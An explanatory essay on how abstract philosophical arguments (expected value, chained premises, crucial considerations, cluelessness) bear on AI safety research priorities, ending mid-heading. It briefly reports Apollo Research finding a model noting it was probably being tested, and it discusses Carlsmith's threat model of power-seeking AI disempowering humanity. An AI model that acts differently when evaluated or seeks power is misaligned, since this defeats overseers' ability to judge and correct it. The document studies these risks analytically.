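# When abstract philosophical arguments should change AI safety research priorities

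## What an abstract argument is and how it can overturn a research priority

AI safety research is technical work on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Researchers mostly choose their problems for ordinary reasons, such as a model misbehaving in a test or criminals using one to break into computer networks. Other reasons come from philosophical arguments about questions such as how many people might live in the far future, whether we live in a computer simulation, and what one person's choice implies about the choices of similar beings elsewhere in the universe. No experiment has tested these arguments, and for some of them it is hard to say what a test would look like. Yet a few of them, if sound, would give researchers reason to switch to different problems.

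### Who sets the priorities, and what it means for one to change

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and sorts the field's problems into four areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers what engineers do before release, such as specifying how a system should behave and checking that it does. Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for the failures that still happen. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society.

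In practice, however, the field's priorities come from funders, from AI companies deciding what their own safety teams work on, and from individual researchers choosing problems and employers. Nobody runs the field, and a consensus document comes with no funding. Philanthropic funding is concentrated. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The next funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. The estimates for 2026 are less concentrated, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but an argument that convinces a handful of people at one organisation can still redirect a large share of the field's outside money.

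A research priority changes when funding shifts, when people enter or leave the field, or when those already in it choose a different problem. All of these have happened for reasons that have little to do with philosophy. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its staff had seen better AI models make empirical safety work more tractable, and had concluded that the field now lacked funding and talent more than useful research directions. The choice of problem has changed too. Societal resilience became a separate heading in the Singapore list only in 2026, after a year of growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

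A forecast, like an event, can lead an organization to give a problem more staff time. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was reasonable to expect a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) within 20 years. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, calls that estimate an important part of the case for giving AI risk so much of the senior generalist staff's time.

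The field started from philosophical arguments rather than observations of this sort. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the risk of human extinction, which a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned into five technical problems. Coefficient Giving made its first grants in the area in 2015, and its chief executive recalls that the funding "felt highly speculative at the time". So abstract arguments have influenced research before, at least alongside other reasons.

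### Abstractness is a matter of degree

An a priori argument draws its support mainly from reasoning about concepts and cases, with little or no support from observation or experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the idea with pairs of sentences. Anyone who understands "all crows are birds" has reason enough to believe it, but a person is justified in believing "all crows are black" only after looking at some crows or trusting someone who has.

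A belief can be justified a priori without being certain. Kant may well have been justified, on reflection alone, in believing that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events happen at random. Evidence can defeat a belief that never rested on evidence, so facts can count against a philosophical argument.

Most arguments people use mix abstract reasoning with empirical claims. The encyclopedia's example of a mixed case is the ruby. A person can know from the concept that a ruby must be red, but it took chemistry to discover that it must be aluminium oxide. Arguments about priorities are mixed in a similar way. Longtermism, for example, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, splits the case for it into two claims. The empirical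 claim is that people alive now can improve the lives of a very large number of future people, in expectation. The normative claim is that this fact makes the long-term future the proper focus of our moral attention.

Physics, biology and history bear on the first claim but not on the second, at least not directly. Even the first, empirical claim depends on assumptions that nobody can check soon. For instance, Carlsmith agrees with the philosopher David Thorstad that the case requires the yearly risk of extinction to fall very low within a fairly short time, since otherwise averting a catastrophe today leaves humanity exposed to the next one. A useful way to judge how abstract an argument is, then, is to ask which of its premises could be overturned by observations we could feasibly make, and how much of the conclusion would fall with them.

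### How an unlikely claim can win a budget

Two pieces of vocabulary explain how such an argument gets a grip on practical decisions. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

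EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given act a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Carlsmith mentions a choice between a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives and a guarantee of saving one. The gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, against 1 for the guarantee, so a person who maximises expected value takes the gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a closely related rule, maximising expected utility, as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

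Cotra encountered these consequences at Open Philanthropy, which divided its giving between three "worldviews". One focused on helping people in the present and near future, another gave great weight to animals, and the third was longtermist. Cotra said the foundation might find that it should spend all its money according to a worldview its staff thought only 1% or 10% likely to be right, because that worldview implied it could do so much more good.

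Suppose we have 10% credence in a view on which a grant to one cause does 1,000 units of good, and 90% credence in a rival view on which a grant to a different cause does 1 unit. If each cause is worthless on the other view, the expected values are 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first grant has more than a hundred times the expected value of the second, and to reverse that ranking by doubt alone, a sceptic would have to lower the credence in the first view below about 0.1%.

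All this assumes that the two views measure good on a common scale, which is itself a shaky philosophical premise. Cotra did not want to rely on the multiplication alone and favoured a mix of methods, including simply dividing the money in proportion to credence in each view.

### Crucial considerations

Bostrom (2014), in the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for a discovery that would overturn a priority, rather than just adjust a plan, if people took it into account. Bostrom's example is a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out the exact bearing and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere and the careful work on the bearing is useless.

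For a utilitarian, who judges every plan by the total wellbeing it produces, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more precisely as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. The final aim stays the same, but the value of a particular way of pursuing it changes. He uses the term "crucial consideration component" for an argument, idea or piece of data that settles nothing alone but has a good chance of playing a central part in a crucial consideration once someone finds the missing piece. A later crucial consideration may reverse the conclusion drawn from an earlier one, and Bostrom calls a series of these reversals a deliberation ladder.

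A crucial consideration can also come from an experiment. Casper and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that its output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not give reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. For a team whose safety plan rests on behavioural tests, this finding is close to a crucial consideration because it casts doubt on the evidence the team relies on.

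Other candidates require no new data at all, or very little. Three families of them come up again and again:

- **Anthropic reasoning**, which has no connection with the company of that name, is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists as an observer at a certain place and time. Philosophers have used it to draw conclusions about how long humanity will last and how many observers the universe contains.
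- **Infinite ethics** is the study of how to compare outcomes or actions when the total value at stake may be infinite. If the universe already holds an infinite amount of happiness, for example, adding one more happy life does not make the total any larger.
- **Acausal cooperation** starts from the thought that a person's choice can be evidence of what similar agents choose, even agents too far away for any signal to pass between them. On one proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, this gives a person reason to help fulfil the values of such agents, since doing so is evidence that they are doing the same in return.

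### The train to crazy town

Cotra compares following arguments like these to riding a "train going to crazy town", an image that came up as a description of Open Philanthropy's own staff. The near-termists get off before Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste, which appeals to the vast population the future could hold, makes reducing existential risk the only thing worth doing. The longtermists stay on, "and there may be further stops". By Cotra's account, the near-termists did care about future people, and funded work on eradicating malaria partly for their sake, but they would not give up every other worthwhile goal because of one philosophical argument.

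Carlsmith's thesis covers the further stops, including anthropic reasoning, simulation arguments and infinite ethics, and also mentions acausal influence. Carlsmith suggests that longtermism may not be weird enough by the standards of the philosophy that led to it, whereas critics usually complain that it is too weird. Anthropic and simulation arguments cast doubt on longtermism's empirical claim that we live very early in a civilisation that may fill the reachable universe. Infinite ethics challenges its normative claim, because even an astronomical finite future looks small next to a possible infinite gain.

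This puts anyone who has accepted one strange conclusion in an awkward position. Longtermists have typically heard the objection that their view is too strange, and have answered that the argument for it is good. They then meet a second argument that uses the same materials (large numbers, probabilities, a willingness to depart from common sense) to reach an even stranger conclusion. If they reject it for being too strange, they concede their critics' objection. If they accept it, they have to keep following such arguments, and Carlsmith argues that in places the theories break down rather than just giving odd answers. Cotra felt the pressure to concede. Cotra had been more in favour of going "all in" on astronomical waste, but found the conclusions further along uncomfortable, and came to sympathise more with people who had stopped one step earlier.

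One respectable way to accept the first argument and reject the second is to find a false premise that appears only in the second. This reason doesn't depend on how strange the conclusion is. But people have to look for such a mistake in each argument separately, and often nobody has found one. Refusing to follow any abstract philosophical argument is also harder than it sounds because, as Carlsmith points out, everyday common sense contains many philosophical assumptions, and what seems obvious to one group of people looks radical to another.

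Carlsmith later criticized the metaphor in the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). He thinks that calling an argument "crazy" prejudges it, and that "train" is worse because it suggests a single line with the stops in a fixed order and one place to get off. Someone can reject longtermism and still have to face the problems of infinite ethics. Carlsmith treats strange arguments as clues that there is something to learn, but sets a much higher bar for acting on them.

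That relieves some of the pressure, because nobody has to choose a stop. But a funder who gives one strange argument a large budget and another a few weeks of reading still needs a reason for the difference. Carlsmith's own standard is whether an idea feels thoroughly convincing or merely clever, and two careful people could easily apply it with opposite results.

### Truth, action and timing

Disputes about these arguments often run together three questions that can have different answers:

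1. Is the conclusion true, or at least likely enough to take seriously?
2. Would it change what anyone should do?
3. Does anyone have to settle it now?

An argument can be right without changing what should be funded. Carlsmith thinks the best simulation arguments are forceful, but finds it unclear whether they defeat longtermism or only lower the expected value of longtermist projects somewhat. Many of those projects, such as reducing the risk of engineered pandemics, also look good to people who care mainly about the next few decades, so two funders can disagree about the philosophy and still fund the same work. Conversely, in the budget example above, a view that was probably false determined how all the money was spent. Even a true and important argument can leave a grantmaker without a plan for what to fund. Coefficient Giving remarks in its letter that there is a large gap between a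 high-quality theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety work and a funding plan.

Whether to settle a question now is a separate issue. If a question is hard and can wait, it may be sensible to study it a little and leave the decision to future people who know more. Carlsmith develops this idea under the name "wisdom longtermism". But some questions cannot wait. Carlsmith notes that if we are living in a simulation, the wiser descendants who were supposed to take over the inquiry may never exist.

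## How doubt accumulates along a chain of premises

An abstract argument for changing a priority usually depends on several premises all being true. A reader can find each premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because small doubts about many premises add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Probability theory can be used to calculate how quickly that doubt grows.

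### The product rule

If an argument needs premises A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them are true is

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a premise is true given that all the earlier ones are. This matters because premises are often related. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Jeff Kaufman estimates the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future medicine will revive people who were frozen at death. The plan fails if society collapses or if the company storing the bodies goes out of business, but a collapse would probably put the company out of business too. Kaufman therefore estimates the chance that the company fails if society survives, which avoids counting the same disaster twice.

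Here is what is left when someone has the same credence in every premise, given the ones before it:

| Credence in each premise | 3 premises | 6 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Most people would call a premise plausible if they thought it 80% likely to be true, but if an argument needs ten such premises, the chance that all of them hold is only about 11%. For the chance to be even, we would need to be about 93% confident in each premise.

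In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson estimated the chance that cryonics would work, also by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. Civilisation has to keep advancing technically, the cryonics organisation has to keep the body frozen, and someone has to be willing and allowed to pay for the revival. Brain science has to produce workable models of the relevant cells. Several other steps concern scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer, and the last requires the simulated person to be similar enough to the original for the original to care about them. Hanson gave the brain-science step 50% and the other nine 80% each, for a product of about 6.7%.

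Karnofsky uses this chain as a warning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell. If one of the ten steps deserves a far lower probability, such as one in 100,000, the calculation is "completely off". Replacing one of Hanson's 80% steps with that figure lowers the total from 6.7% to less than one in a million. A necessary step that Hanson didn't think of would lower the total as much if it were unlikely enough.

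The possible errors are also lopsided. An estimate of 80% for a step can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, since no probability can exceed 100%, but it can be too high by any factor. Karnofsky infers that people who reason this way will tend to overestimate how well an unusual plan will turn out. Estimates of the same outcome also vary a lot. Kaufman collected other people's step-by-step estimates for cryonics in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), and their odds of success ranged from 1:4 to 1:435.

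### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns of the opposite error of making a likely event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. The main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%.

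By the time Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had got through the first four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's success doesn't show on its own that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster supposed, and so has a better chance at the last two. Silver apparently didn't allow for this in his later figures.

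Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people treat the stages as more independent than they are. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if those stages really happened. He also thinks people drift towards middling probabilities. The market price implied about 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other, and a forecaster who gave those figures in advance would have sounded overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the text on the explanatory website Arbital, adds that a long list of stages may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts.

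The third problem is that a conclusion can be true even though one of the premises is false. The full probability of a conclusion C that follows from the premises is

P(C) = P(all) + P(C | some premise is false) × P(some premise is false)

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives only a minimum probability for its conclusion, which could still be true if a premise is false. Ten premises at 80% each give an 11% chance that all of them are true. If the conclusion has a 5% chance of being true when a premise fails, its total probability is about 15%. If that chance is 30%, the total is about 37%, most of which doesn't depend on the argument.

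Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy" because it confuses a method with some mistakes people make in using it. One reader, who had competed in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. The product rule is a theorem, so the method's reliability depends on whether people can supply the right probabilities.

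Hanson's *Cryonics Chances* (2024) has some rough evidence that they can't. Hanson polled his followers on eight steps, asking for the chance of each one given that all the earlier ones had gone right, and then asked for the total chance of success. The typical answers for the steps multiplied to a figure about 60 times smaller than the typical answer for the total. This doesn't tell us which figure was nearer the truth. But the first two steps, dying in circumstances that allow freezing and then being frozen well, are ones for which there are records. Respondents put the chance of failure at around 69%, and Hanson says the actual rate is far lower. On those two steps, at least, they were too pessimistic, as Yudkowsky would predict. (Hanson's own figures for the eight steps multiply to 4%.)

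So a long chain can mislead in either direction, often depending on the author's motives. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, while an advocate has an incentive to leave some out.

### Carlsmith's estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, breaks one of the central arguments of AI safety into a chain of premises and assigns a probability to each. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The worry is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with a badly chosen one may try to take power from us. Carlsmith estimates how likely this is to end in an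 existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

One of the report's sharpest critics on method is Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. The last column below holds the figures that Soares chose quickly for the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares |
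|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
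| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Carlsmith's figures come to about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Soares's figures come to about 69%.

Carlsmith rightly calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Raising every credence in his column by just ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) brings the total to about 13%, and lowering every one by ten brings it below 2%.

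Karnofsky's worry about a single badly overestimated step also applies here. David Thorstad, who reviewed the report, gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, for a total of 0.00002%. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith in the first premise and slightly more confident in the sixth. Replacing Carlsmith's figures for the third and fifth premises with Thorstad's makes the total 32,000 times smaller.

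Yudkowsky's objections apply less clearly to Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, and he warns readers that it is hard to imagine the earlier ones being true and adjust their estimates enough. In his reply to Soares, he said he was considering revising his estimate for the fifth premise for this reason. A world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be much closer to losing control altogether than he had allowed. He also points out that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives a lower bound on the risk, since it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. He doubts that those routes account for most of the risk, because nearly every story of such a catastrophe involves something like his premises.

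Soares objects most to middling probabilities. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50% will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-premise version, which also comes to about 5%. But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement isn't much of a check. Soares's own estimates show a small version of the effect, at 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

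He also thinks we should split survival into premises, as we do catastrophe. Suppose that to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that the result depends on whether we really need all three, which is far from certain. He also thinks some claims are conjunctive by nature. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely events, so it would be silly to assess it in one piece. He thinks the AI argument has at least two or three separate parts however anyone phrases it.

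I think Carlsmith has the better of this particular exchange, though

 neither way of counting steps explains most of the disagreement. In the three-premise version Carlsmith gives 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%. Putting Soares's first figure into Carlsmith's chain raises the total only to 6%. Putting in the other two raises it to 59%. Those two concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people would fail to contain unsafe ones. Soares expects society to squander any warning, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic, while Carlsmith expects that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. They would have to settle that by arguing about AI and politics.

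### When the argument itself may be flawed

The calculations so far assume that whoever built the argument made no mistake in building it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop that assumption. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they point out, it gives only the probability on condition that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster, the probability we want is

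P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound then adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

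A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may lie in the background theory. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. It may lie in the model. American weapons designers left out a reaction when they predicted that a bomb tested in 1954 would yield four to eight megatons, and it yielded 15. Or the mistake may be in the arithmetic. One reader of Hanson's ten-step cryonics post put in much lower numbers, got 0.0000135%, and called it about one in a billion, when it is about one in seven million.

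Such mistakes are more likely in long arguments. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used around 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, Ord and colleagues calculate, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. They repaired it and still concluded that the risk was tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about the later Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

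The correction matters most for extreme estimates. A small chance of error might move a 10% risk only to 10.001%. But Thorstad puts the risk from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that estimate is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times higher. Doubt also lowers estimates that are close to certain. Suppose an argument makes a conclusion 99.9% likely, but we think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If we would give the conclusion only a 1% chance without the argument, we should be about 90% confident in it.

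The weak point is P(X | unsound), which largely determines the answer. Ord and colleagues admit that in the collider case we have very little idea what it should be. A critic might add that if such a guess is enough to justify alarm, we could never safely drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper, concluding that even someone who thinks it is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

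Adding independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that they would lose their charge only if they could also decay, and that if both claims failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous cases. Unlike a chain, which fails if any step is wrong, this kind of case loses its support only if every argument is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. This is part of the appeal of what Karnofsky calls cluster thinking, which weighs several perspectives instead of relying on one chain.

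### What a low credence leaves open

To decide whether to act on one of these probabilities, a person has to compare it with a break-even point that depends on the stakes and the price. Hanson thought that even a 5% chance of revival could justify buying cryonics. Someone who earns $50,000 a year, values a year of life at twice that, and discounts future years at 2% would value a very long life at about $5 million. Hanson halves this because the buyer may only half identify with the person who wakes up. A 5% chance of $2.5 million is worth $125,000, which was about the highest price on the market. At odds of one in 435, the same purchase is worth less than $6,000.

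*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this to public risks: the greater the possible disaster, the lower the probability that justifies taking it seriously. The obvious objection is that a large enough imagined disaster would then forbid almost anything, which is a form of the problem of fanaticism. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That is true of Carlsmith's 5% but not of Thorstad's figure, and this matters to a funder. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $100 million research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, ignoring future generations. On Carlsmith's original estimate, the programme would save four million lives in expectation, at $25 each. On Thorstad's, it would save about 16, at more than $6 million each. Soares's 77% would make the programme about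 15 times as cost-effective as Carlsmith's 5% does, but a funder who accepted either of those two figures would pay for it.

The assumption that the programme removes one hundredth of the risk matters just as much as the credence. If it removed only a millionth, it would save about 400 lives on Carlsmith's estimate, at $250,000 each, and a funder might well find a better use for the money. Carlsmith's report doesn't estimate this fraction. It leaves aside which interventions are available and how they compare with work on other problems.

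## Arguments whose conclusion reverses with one more step

Doubt about a premise usually makes a research programme look less valuable. Thorstad's low estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, implies that safety research is poor value for money, but not that it is harmful. Some arguments are more unsettling, because one more step can make a programme that looked good look harmful, and the step after that can make it look good again.

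### Seven steps on nanotechnology

Bostrom calls such a series of reversals a deliberation ladder. He illustrates it with whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. Some of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

| Step | Consideration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
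| 2 | It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Someone will develop it sooner or later, and the risks are greater if irresponsible people do | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare | Don't add funding |
| 5 | Serious preparation starts only once a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare | Fund it as fast as possible |
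| 6 | AI far beyond human ability, or surveillance of everyone, could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the reverse, so it is better for one of them to come first | Oppose funding |
| 7 | Opposition would alienate scientists whom a small group might otherwise persuade to add safeguards | Stop opposing it |

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the seventh step is the last. His other ladder, on whether to vote, has ten steps. At the seventh, the voter decides that anyone who has reasoned this far must be an unusually good judge of candidates and should vote. At the eighth, the voter decides that such a person should not vote, because their time is too valuable to spend on it.

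Some steps are open to challenge. Step 5 assumes that people will ignore a danger until a project is huge, and step 6 assumes that every important technology will arrive eventually unless civilisation collapses. But the verdict can change even if nobody has made a mistake. The medical benefits in step 1 are just as real after step 2, but the weapons matter more. The chains of premises that Hanson and Carlsmith multiplied out can fail when a premise is false, whereas a ladder's recommendation can be wrong even when every premise so far is true, because nobody has thought of the next step.

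Some invented numbers show what this does to an estimate. Suppose a project looks worth 100 units of good, and three considerations remain undiscovered. Each has an independent chance q of reversing the effect without changing its size. The expected value is then

EV = 100 × (1 − 2q)³

If q is 30%, the project has a 53% chance of doing good and an expected value of 6.4. That is a large reduction, but a cheap project could still be worth doing. If q is 60%, the expected value is −0.8. Anyone who can estimate q can therefore treat the ladder as ordinary uncertainty, but q is hard to estimate. Every new step in Bostrom's example reversed the verdict, but he chose the example to illustrate reversals, so it is weak evidence of how often they happen.

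Bostrom thinks ladders are most likely to trouble people who try to maximise wellbeing across the whole future. Billions of people have pursued health, family and a career and learned from the results, but nobody has that kind of experience with improving the next billion years. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues can send announcements more easily. The list's main effect on the world may be to speed up AI very slightly, so Bostrom thinks the secretary may have made things worse in expectation.

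### Simple and complex cluelessness

In philosophy, cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an act's total effects are good or bad. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a harmless kind from a more serious one.

Suppose someone stops to help an elderly woman across a road. This changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people then conceive a different child from the one they would have had, and everything that child does is a consequence of the help. These consequences are probably much bigger than the help itself, and there is no reason to expect them to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average.

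In expectation, however, these long-run effects do cancel. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. We should give the two stories equal credence, so they make no difference to the choice. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no problem.

The philosopher James Lenman had objected that this relies on a faulty principle, that we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Suppose we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The principle gives a 50% chance that the cover is red if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if we list every colour a cover might have. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that we can't do without it,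 since even the statistics of medical trials depend on something like it.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reason to think one act's unforeseen effects will be substantially better than another's, some reason to think they will be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it, since parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. None of these arguments is cancelled by a matching argument for the opposite conclusion, and an unsettled debate doesn't justify giving each side a probability of 50%. *The Cluelessness Objection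 Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

### A range of probabilities

One response to evidence like this is to stop using a single probability. A person with imprecise credences has a set of probabilities for each claim and treats none of them as the right one.

A hypothetical grant does 10 units of good if it works and 10 units of harm if it backfires. If p is the probability that it works, its expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the evidence only narrows p to between 40% and 75%, the expected value is between −2 and +5. Making no grant is worth 0, which is better than the grant at one end of the range and worse at the other. The usual rule, to choose the act with the highest expected value, therefore doesn't determine whether to make the grant.

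The two options aren't tied, either. If they were, adding one unit to the grant would settle the matter, but it only moves the grant's range to between −1 and +6. Defenders of imprecise credences argue that the evidence doesn't favour the middle of the original range over any other point. They therefore reject using the midpoint, +1.5, as the grant's expected value, which would give a reason to make the grant.

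In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) applies this to charity using the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Under this rule, we may make the grant or not. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bednets could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation looks like the obvious choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

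But both donations might change the chance of human extinction very slightly. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that cutting that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a donation that saved one child would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction by more than about one in 10¹⁶. Nobody can estimate the effects of bednets that precisely. Giving to Make-A-Wish will therefore be better on some reasonable probabilities, so the maximality rule permits either gift.

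Mogensen expects the same to hold for work aimed directly at the far future, including work on the dangers of AI, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims. This part of the case is weaker because bednets would affect extinction only by accident, whereas safety researchers are trying to prevent it, which is at least some reason to expect their effect to be in the right direction. Mogensen acknowledges that he can't prove our credences should be so spread out. He is inclined to think that the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them.

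### Possibilities nobody has thought of

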